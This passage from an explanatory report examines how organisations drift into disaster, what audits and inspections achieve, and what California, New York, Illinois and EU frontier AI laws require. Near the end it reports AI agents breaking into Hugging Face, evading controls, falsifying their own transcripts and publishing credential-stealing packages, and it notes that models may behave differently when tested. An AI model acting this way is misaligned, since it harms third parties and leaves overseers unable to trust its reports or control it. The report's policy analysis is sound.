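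Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". The division of labour is enough to keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides anything. The operators who ran the plant never saw the memo by the engineer who understood the fault. AI developers could easily have the same problem, since their customers run models in ways that their own testers may never have tried.

Perrow treated the accident as a normal one, and what happened in the control room fits his theory. More than a hundred alarms went off, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. But the accident was foreseeable, because a very similar incident had happened 18 months earlier. The commission also noted that, by the estimates in a 1974 safety study, the industry should have expected an accident like this by then. The operators could not have worked all this out during the emergency, but someone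 could have told them beforehand.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

When Airbus announced a more efficient rival to the 737, Boeing chose to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines costly simulator training for pilots. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

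According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS before both crashes, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The 737 MAX is the standard example of weak oversight, but it is also an example of a warning that failed to reach the people who needed it. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft nearly crashed. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the control that MCAS was moving. The captain reported some of the warnings he had seen but did not mention this remedy, so the next crew didn't know about it.

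Congress had mandated the programme that let Boeing's employees do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Good Morning America reported. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the arrangement seemed safe, and the FAA trusted Boeing where it should have checked. Both later suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman.

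Boeing's culture was part of the problem. CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reported that several of the company's engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about MCAS, but nobody fixed it. But the case for outside regulation is at least as strong as the case for better culture. An independent engineer with access to the design could have noticed that MCAS relied on a single sensor without knowing anything about Boeing's culture. A regulator that did its own checks could also have refused to certify the aircraft, however much Boeing wanted to sell it. Barkett and colleagues accept that a strong internal culture needs independent oversight to work as intended.

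### Peer pressure in the nuclear industry

After Three Mile Island, the President's Commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting the legal requirements was not enough. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates each plant against standards stricter than the law but cannot fine or close a plant. Instead, it relies on peer pressure among its members and shares its evaluations with an insurer that the utilities sponsor.

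The utilities had good reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, also credits a shared crisis, a strong industry leader and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using the institute's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read the institute's reports but could not use them as a basis for regulatory action. Plants were thus subject to both peer pressure and regulation, though the GAO did not measure whether the institute made them safer.

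The arrangement left the public with less information. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry in a confidential one. The institute's officials argued that utilities would be less candid if outsiders could read its evaluations.

The audit describes another case at Davis-Besse that should worry anyone who wants inspectors to concentrate on organisations. In 1984, an NRC team inspected the plant's management controls. The following year, equipment failures and operators' mistakes disabled the system that supplied water to its steam generators. The inspectors had not detected the potential for such extensive failures. The NRC then replaced these inspections with ones in which inspectors start with the equipment and examine the management if they find a fault.

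AI companies could set up a similar institute, and the small number of frontier developers would make this easier. But World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that nuclear operators depend completely on government permission, which gives them a strong reason to keep the public's trust. Most AI developers don't need a licence to train a model. Most American utilities at the time also had local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor take their customers. An institute for AI companies would probably need more support from the law than the nuclear one did.

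### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in these disasters and argue that all of them are now at work in AI development.

| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI development, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launches; Boeing's race with Airbus | Companies and countries compete to be first, so people who urge caution have to overcome those who urge speed |
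| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that returned safely with damaged seals | A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, which makes stricter standards harder to argue for next time |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings about the valve that never reached operators | Safety staff, product teams and executives work separately, and test findings may carry no authority |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees certifying Boeing's aircraft | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

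They conclude that an organisation can complete every safety process and still fail, because its standards can drift through those same processes as each approval becomes a precedent for the next. *Challenger*'s last flight went through every readiness review that NASA required. The number of reviews an AI company has completed is therefore little evidence of how safe it is. A review can still prevent a disaster if the reviewer is independent, sees the relevant evidence and has the power to say no.

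The evidence that AI companies have these problems is uneven. Companies are known to write their own safety frameworks, but Barkett and colleagues cite mostly theoretical work for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA. That work includes the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which contains no observations of an actual release decision. The word "erosion" also fits poorly, because there was hardly any oversight to erode. Barkett and colleagues reply, in effect, that this makes the situation worse, because a new industry has no established standard to drift away from, as NASA did, and a dangerous practice can become the standard.

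One recommendation is that safety teams report through managers who are not responsible for release dates, and that those teams be able to delay or stop a release. Executives would have to answer safety objections in writing, and staff could take an objection to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release. Such rules might have made a difference before the Challenger launch in 1986. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager, testified that he had decided not to pass the Thiokol engineers' concerns up to the next level.

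Outside the company, they want evaluators that don't depend on developers for access or money, anonymous incident reporting, and investigators who publish their findings in full, as American air accident investigators do. They would also require new evidence of safety at each stage of a release, even if nothing had gone wrong in the previous one.

Many of these proposals are rules, and Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules alone are unlikely to stop a drift that happens through rule-following. But the proposals would mostly change who can stop a release and who sees the evidence, and a rule that gives someone a veto is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one that requires another form.

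### Why copying good practices may not work

Kroll and colleagues draw on many of the same disasters but are more doubtful about recommended practices, such as appointing an official critic to argue against each release. They cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the group saw it as a formality. A critic also needs information, independence, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

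They have similar doubts about the premortem, which Barkett and colleagues recommend. In this exercise, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. This makes it acceptable for people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. But managers may become overconfident if they think the exercise has dealt with the risk.

Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can misuse a sound practice. Its risk department ran a test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, when the bank should have reduced the risk. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which started the run that destroyed it.

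Kroll and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments that managers make before they know what they will have to give up to keep them. Large technology companies use a version of this called an error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can often overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

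An AI company could promise in advance to delay a release if a model fails certain tests. But error budgets, which pause software releases after too much downtime, work partly because outages are frequent, easy to measure and bad for business. A company can't use a monthly count of catastrophes to decide when to pause releases, and it may lose money by delaying a model whose dangers would fall mainly on other people. Kroll and colleagues propose that outsiders enforce such a commitment.

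### How much the disasters prove

All three cases are failures, which limits what we can conclude from them. Suppose 100 organisations run hazardous projects, and 90 of them rush their work and ignore warnings. Three of those 90 have a disaster. Someone who studies only the disasters will find rushing and ignored warnings every time, yet 87 organisations with the same habits have no disaster. The ten careful organisations have none either, but at the overall rate of 3%, ten organisations would average only 0.3 disasters, so their record is almost no evidence that care prevents disasters.

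Barkett and colleagues say they chose their cases because the records are unusually complete, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. That is a fair defence of a claim about mechanisms, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that AI companies are structurally predisposed to fail. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in all five industries it covered. This suggests that the habit is common, but if careful and careless firms both have it, it may not help much in predicting which will have an accident. Statistical studies of safety culture can help test this.

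Hindsight causes a related problem. Boisjoly's warning now looks decisive because the seal failed, but complex projects produce many warnings, and those that turn out to be wrong don't lead to public inquiries. Investigators who know the outcome may also blame a bad culture for a decision they would have called reasonable if the shuttle had landed safely. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence for their theory appears only after the failure it predicts. They say that the resignations of AI safety researchers and the changes in company policies are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

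AI systems are also harder to inspect than rockets. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but when a model behaves strangely, its developers may not know whether the behaviour is a warning sign. Barkett and colleagues respond that this makes their concern more serious, because people can't correct problems they can't see. They may be right about the danger, but the difficulty of inspecting models also makes their theory harder to test. An outsider can't easily show that a company has learned to ignore warnings if nobody agrees on what counts as a warning.

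Barkett and colleagues also consider the objection that AI companies know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did. Several of these companies employ large safety teams and discuss the dangers in public. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness won't prevent drift if the structures that cause it remain, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The *Challenger* disaster partly supports their answer, since Mulloy knew about the damaged seals and kept waiving the constraint. But the comparison isn't exact, because NASA did not have a research field warning it about normalised deviance.

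### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test of whether companies are learning or drifting. Researchers would collect successive versions of each company's safety framework, record whether each change made it stricter or looser, and compare the dates with outside events. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety, and the thresholds for action should become clearer or stronger. If they are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive. Researchers could add former staff's public statements to the same timeline to see whether independent accounts agree.

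Barkett and colleagues have not carried out this test, and some results would be hard to interpret. A rival's release of a powerful model is both a competitive threat and new information about what such models can do, so a company that changes its framework a week later might be responding to either. The most informative cases would be those where drift and learning predict different changes. It would suggest drift if a company loosened a rule after a rival's launch without citing any new safety evidence, and learning if it tightened a rule after finding a fault, even though this hurt its business.

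A company's practices could also drift while its written framework stayed the same. The readiness papers for *Challenger*'s last flight were several inches thick but contained no mention of the problem with the O-rings.

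## Field experiments and statistics from other regulated industries

Histories of disasters leave out the careless organisations that avoided one by luck. Researchers can include them by measuring many firms at once. In a few cases, a reform has applied to firms chosen at random rather than to volunteers, which might have been more careful to begin with.

### Auditors the client cannot dismiss

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, in which some factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

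Under the old system's rules, auditors needed a licence, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to have these audits in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, the rules changed in four ways:

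1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

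Duflo and colleagues also sent the colleges to some of the plants still under the old rules, to find out how much auditors lied there. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for fine particles, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the reduction was not just because more honest auditors had signed up.

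Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to fear an honest audit. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

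The pollution estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Two years may also have been too short for plants to start corrupting the people who checked the auditors.

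AI developers that choose and pay their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest, and a government could remove it in much the same way, by charging developers a levy and assigning the evaluators itself. Because there are so few developers, it could afford to repeat every audit instead of a fifth of them. Paying auditors for accuracy would also avoid the problem that Bova and colleagues found with bounties, because an auditor would earn as much for a truthful clean report as for finding a violation.

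Auditors' work would be harder to check in AI. In Gujarat, the colleges that checked auditors measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Two competent teams that test whether a model helps with biological weapons may honestly disagree, and paying them to agree could discourage better methods. Gujarat also had more willing auditors than it needed, while few people can evaluate a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a complicated client, which would suit AI.

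Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. Similarly, a model that can detect when it is being tested could change its behaviour for the test. Unannounced checks of its behaviour in real use would be the nearest equivalent to the colleges' visits.

### Random inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit workplaces that have had complaints or accidents, so inspected firms can look more dangerous than others even if inspections work. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* explains that California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces at random, which avoids this bias. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

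In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, but a study of this size could have missed small effects. The comparison also leaves out deterrence, because the uninspected firms knew that an inspector might come and may have taken more care. Having inspectors could therefore reduce injuries by more than 9%.

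The study is good evidence that government inspection can reduce harm without ruining businesses. But it measured ordinary injuries, which are common enough for an effect to show. Random variation in a count of accidents is roughly the square root of the count, so a 9% reduction becomes clear only when the uninspected group has had about 900 accidents. If frontier developers had one serious accident a year in total, and half of these happened at uninspected companies, reaching that number would take about 1,800 years. A regulator would have to judge inspections of AI companies by something more frequent, such as how often inspectors find a monitoring system switched off.

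Regulators can also use injury counts to decide which workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme that targets the most hazardous workplaces, particularly those with two to four times the average injury rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI companies. This matters less when there are only a handful of them, since inspectors could visit them all. Knowing what to look for would be harder, because few AI hazards are as well understood as an unguarded saw in a factory.

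### The chemical industry regulates itself

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours, and required all its members to take part. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The codes set no emissions targets, and the association did not require outside checks at first.

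*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used official emissions data from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of the programme. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade studied, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while doing worse than firms outside the programme.

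King and Lenox's evidence that membership slowed improvement is fairly weak. When they controlled for lasting differences between firms, the effect was no longer statistically significant. With that control, the estimate depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that firms that found pollution especially hard to reduce may have joined to get help. Their slow progress would then make the programme look worse than it was.

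Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking at pressure on each firm's other plants. If officials in New Jersey make Dow Chemical clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but the pressure does not directly reduce pollution at its Louisiana plant. This let them separate the effect of membership from the reasons a particular plant was dirty. They still found that members' plants did no better on average. Their method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it easier to clean up in Louisiana, which may not be quite true.

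Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same researchers studied 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. This would fit Kroll and colleagues' view that companies can bind themselves where safety serves their business.

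From 2005, the programme required members to be certified by a third party. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covers 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and finds no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have had an effect too small to detect. But together with the Gujarat experiment, the result suggests that adding an outside checker is not enough if the checker's incentives stay the same.

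The programme also protected reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a chemical firm's accident did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. An association of AI companies might likewise protect its members' reputations, and calm legislators, without making any model safer.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Outsiders had information about chemical plants because American law required the plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI developers publish no comparable data on the harms their models cause. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a government report credited this research, which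 relied on the emissions data, with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

Frontier AI companies would find it easier to watch each other because there are so few of them, but it would also be harder to find out whether their programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join at the same time, which leaves no outside firms to compare the members with.

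### What staff surveys predict

Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking employees how much they agree with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", and often call the result safety climate. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies. Christian and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, based on six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24, based on 11. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 15% for Christian's figure and 6% for Beus's.

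Safety climate correlates more strongly, between 0.43 and 0.61, with how safely employees say they behave. Some of this correlation probably arises because the same people answer both questions. An employee who likes the company may describe both its management and his own conduct favourably, even if he rarely follows the procedures.

Accidents could also cause low scores, because employees may think less of their company's safety after a colleague gets hurt. Clarke (2006) separated studies that asked about past accidents from those that recorded accidents after the survey. If accidents simply caused low scores, the link should be weaker in the second group, but it was stronger (0.35, against 0.22 for past accidents). Reverse causation is therefore less likely to explain the whole link. However, only six studies recorded accidents after the survey, and something else, such as a shortage of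 money, could cause both low scores and later accidents.

Morrow and colleagues' own study is closer to frontier AI because it concerns a hazardous technology where disasters are very rare. A total of 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites answered the survey in 2010. The sites made up 97% of the industry, so the study did not select for failures. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with its performance in the same year and the next.

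| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Rate of human errors | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
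| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Sites with better survey scores generally performed better, but not on every measure. The scores predicted later reactor shutdowns but had no significant link with workplace accidents in either year. Morrow and colleagues stress that one survey and a set of correlations cannot show that culture caused the difference. These measures also do not record nuclear disasters, so using them as warnings of one means assuming that a plant with many shutdowns is also more likely to have a catastrophe.

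Nearly everybody agreed that safety was their personal responsibility, with an average of 6.5 out of 7, and answers to that question predicted little. Answers about whether colleagues questioned things and reported problems were among the most strongly linked to performance. An AI company that wants to learn about its culture should probably ask staff what happens when a colleague objects to a release, rather than whether they personally care about safety.

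Comparing AI companies by survey would be much harder. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but with five companies it would have to be about 0.88. Researchers could instead compare teams within a large company, but they would miss anything the whole company gets wrong. Staff who expect the results to leak may also answer with the company's reputation in mind.

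Even if a good safety culture reduces accidents, a government may not know how to produce one. An earlier review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the role of regulators in fostering strong safety cultures "remains unclear".

### Punishing managers and protecting people who report

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which few executives had been held accountable for their decisions. Banks must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent the bank from breaking the rules in their area.

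There is much less evidence about the effects of this regime than about audits or inspections. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps run it, published an evaluation in 2020 that relied heavily on surveys and interviews. Most firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but banks have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The rules also took effect for all British banks at once, which left no similar banks without them for comparison. In 2018, regulators used the regime to fine Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case shows that regulators can hold the head of a large company personally liable, but not that doing so makes other executives behave better.

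Regulators could easily list the responsible executives at a handful of AI companies, and the threat of a personal penalty remains even when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. Deciding what counts as reasonable steps would be harder. Bank managers have decades of settled practice to follow, but standard practice in AI may change between the decision and the hearing. A manager who fears being judged in hindsight may spend her time documenting precautions instead of improving them.

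American aviation encourages reporting by protecting the people who report. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected a huge number of reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when it is safe.

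It is much harder to say how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The number of reports doesn't help either, because a rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust the system more.

AI developers could collect many near misses, since their agents run all day and leave logs. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, because a report about an unreleased model may identify the company and even the team. A reporting scheme would need to protect people whose employers can guess who they are. Personal liability could help if it applied to managers who suppress or punish reports, as it did in Staley's case, and not to engineers who admit mistakes.

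## What the frontier AI laws require and what they have changed

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The evidence on these laws so far consists of company documents, a few incidents and much argument about both, whereas researchers who study workplace inspections can count injuries.

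### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. According to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold.

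A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

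California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and executives may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

SB 53 lets the company decide nearly everything in its framework, including which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable and when to hold a model back. The company can also loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But until it does so, breaking the framework violates the law, whereas breaking a voluntary promise damages only the company's reputation. The legal risk also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document for complying with SB 53 and kept its older safety policy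 voluntary.

The law also protects some whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

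Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill in other ways. Under Wei and colleagues' strict definition, this counts as regulatory capture only if the changes went against the public interest. People who disagree about the law also disagree about whether they did.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed considerably from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that some remaining differences matter to companies complying with both.

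New York's act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes.

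SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the only American jurisdiction that requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, according to Dunne (2026). Whistleblower duties and disclosures to the state begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). By then, developers will probably have replaced every model they sell today. The experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests that the audits' value will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

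Dunne thinks the states deliberately coordinated their laws, with California requiring transparency, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring audits. All three laws also allow for future federal legislation. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, though Congress has not yet written any.

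### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

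The Commission alone enforces these rules. It gained the power to fine companies on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and that they can expect "increased trust" in return. Signatories still decide how much systemic risk to accept, though they have to justify the decision to the AI Office.

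The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how EU legislators wrote the act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications, and did not update it when they added general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks would not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding.

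| Law | Developers or models covered | In force | Independent checks on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Not compulsory |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 1 January 2027 | Oversight office, but no compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largely as in California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Compulsory third-party audit |
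| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |

China has concentrated on what AI services show to the public. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that several ministries jointly issued rules on deepfakes in November 2022. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can therefore keep a product off the market, which none of the three American laws allows. But the assessments deal largely with banned content, much of it political, and the measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, including any dangerous model kept inside a laboratory.

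### One breach under two laws

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The Institute for Law & AI shows why from the text. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

- theft of model weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that causes death or injury
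- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm on the catastrophic scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which rules out the first two categories, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The last category might have applied, since the agents evaded controls and some falsified their own transcripts. But the developer has to judge whether the behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe, and the institute thinks no developer can judge this confidently. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell California.

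OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, an apparent success for the European law, but it was unclear whether the law required the report. The act applies to models on the EU market, and the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. However, OpenAI released another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the act. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting it.

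OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Of the three known incidents, the Hugging Face breach is the only one OpenAI is known to have reported. It also disclosed that breach to the public, so it may well have told the AI Office even if no law required it.

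### The record so far

Large developers have published the frameworks that SB 53 requires, but twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, before the law took effect. The existence of these frameworks is therefore poor evidence that the law changed anything. The law might have changed their content, but checking that would take a closer audit.

Outsiders can't count the incident reports that companies have sent to California. The state publishes only an annual summary that combines the reports without naming companies, and the first is due in January 2027. Readers may not be able to tell a careful company that reports everything from a careless one that has many incidents.

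In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Because companies write these frameworks themselves, they can plausibly claim to know what the wording was supposed to mean.

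Neither California's attorney general, under SB 53, nor the European Commission, under its rules for general-purpose models, appears to have penalised anyone. New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce yet. The lack of penalties is hard to interpret because companies may be complying, the rules may be too loose to break, or officials may lack the staff to notice a violation.

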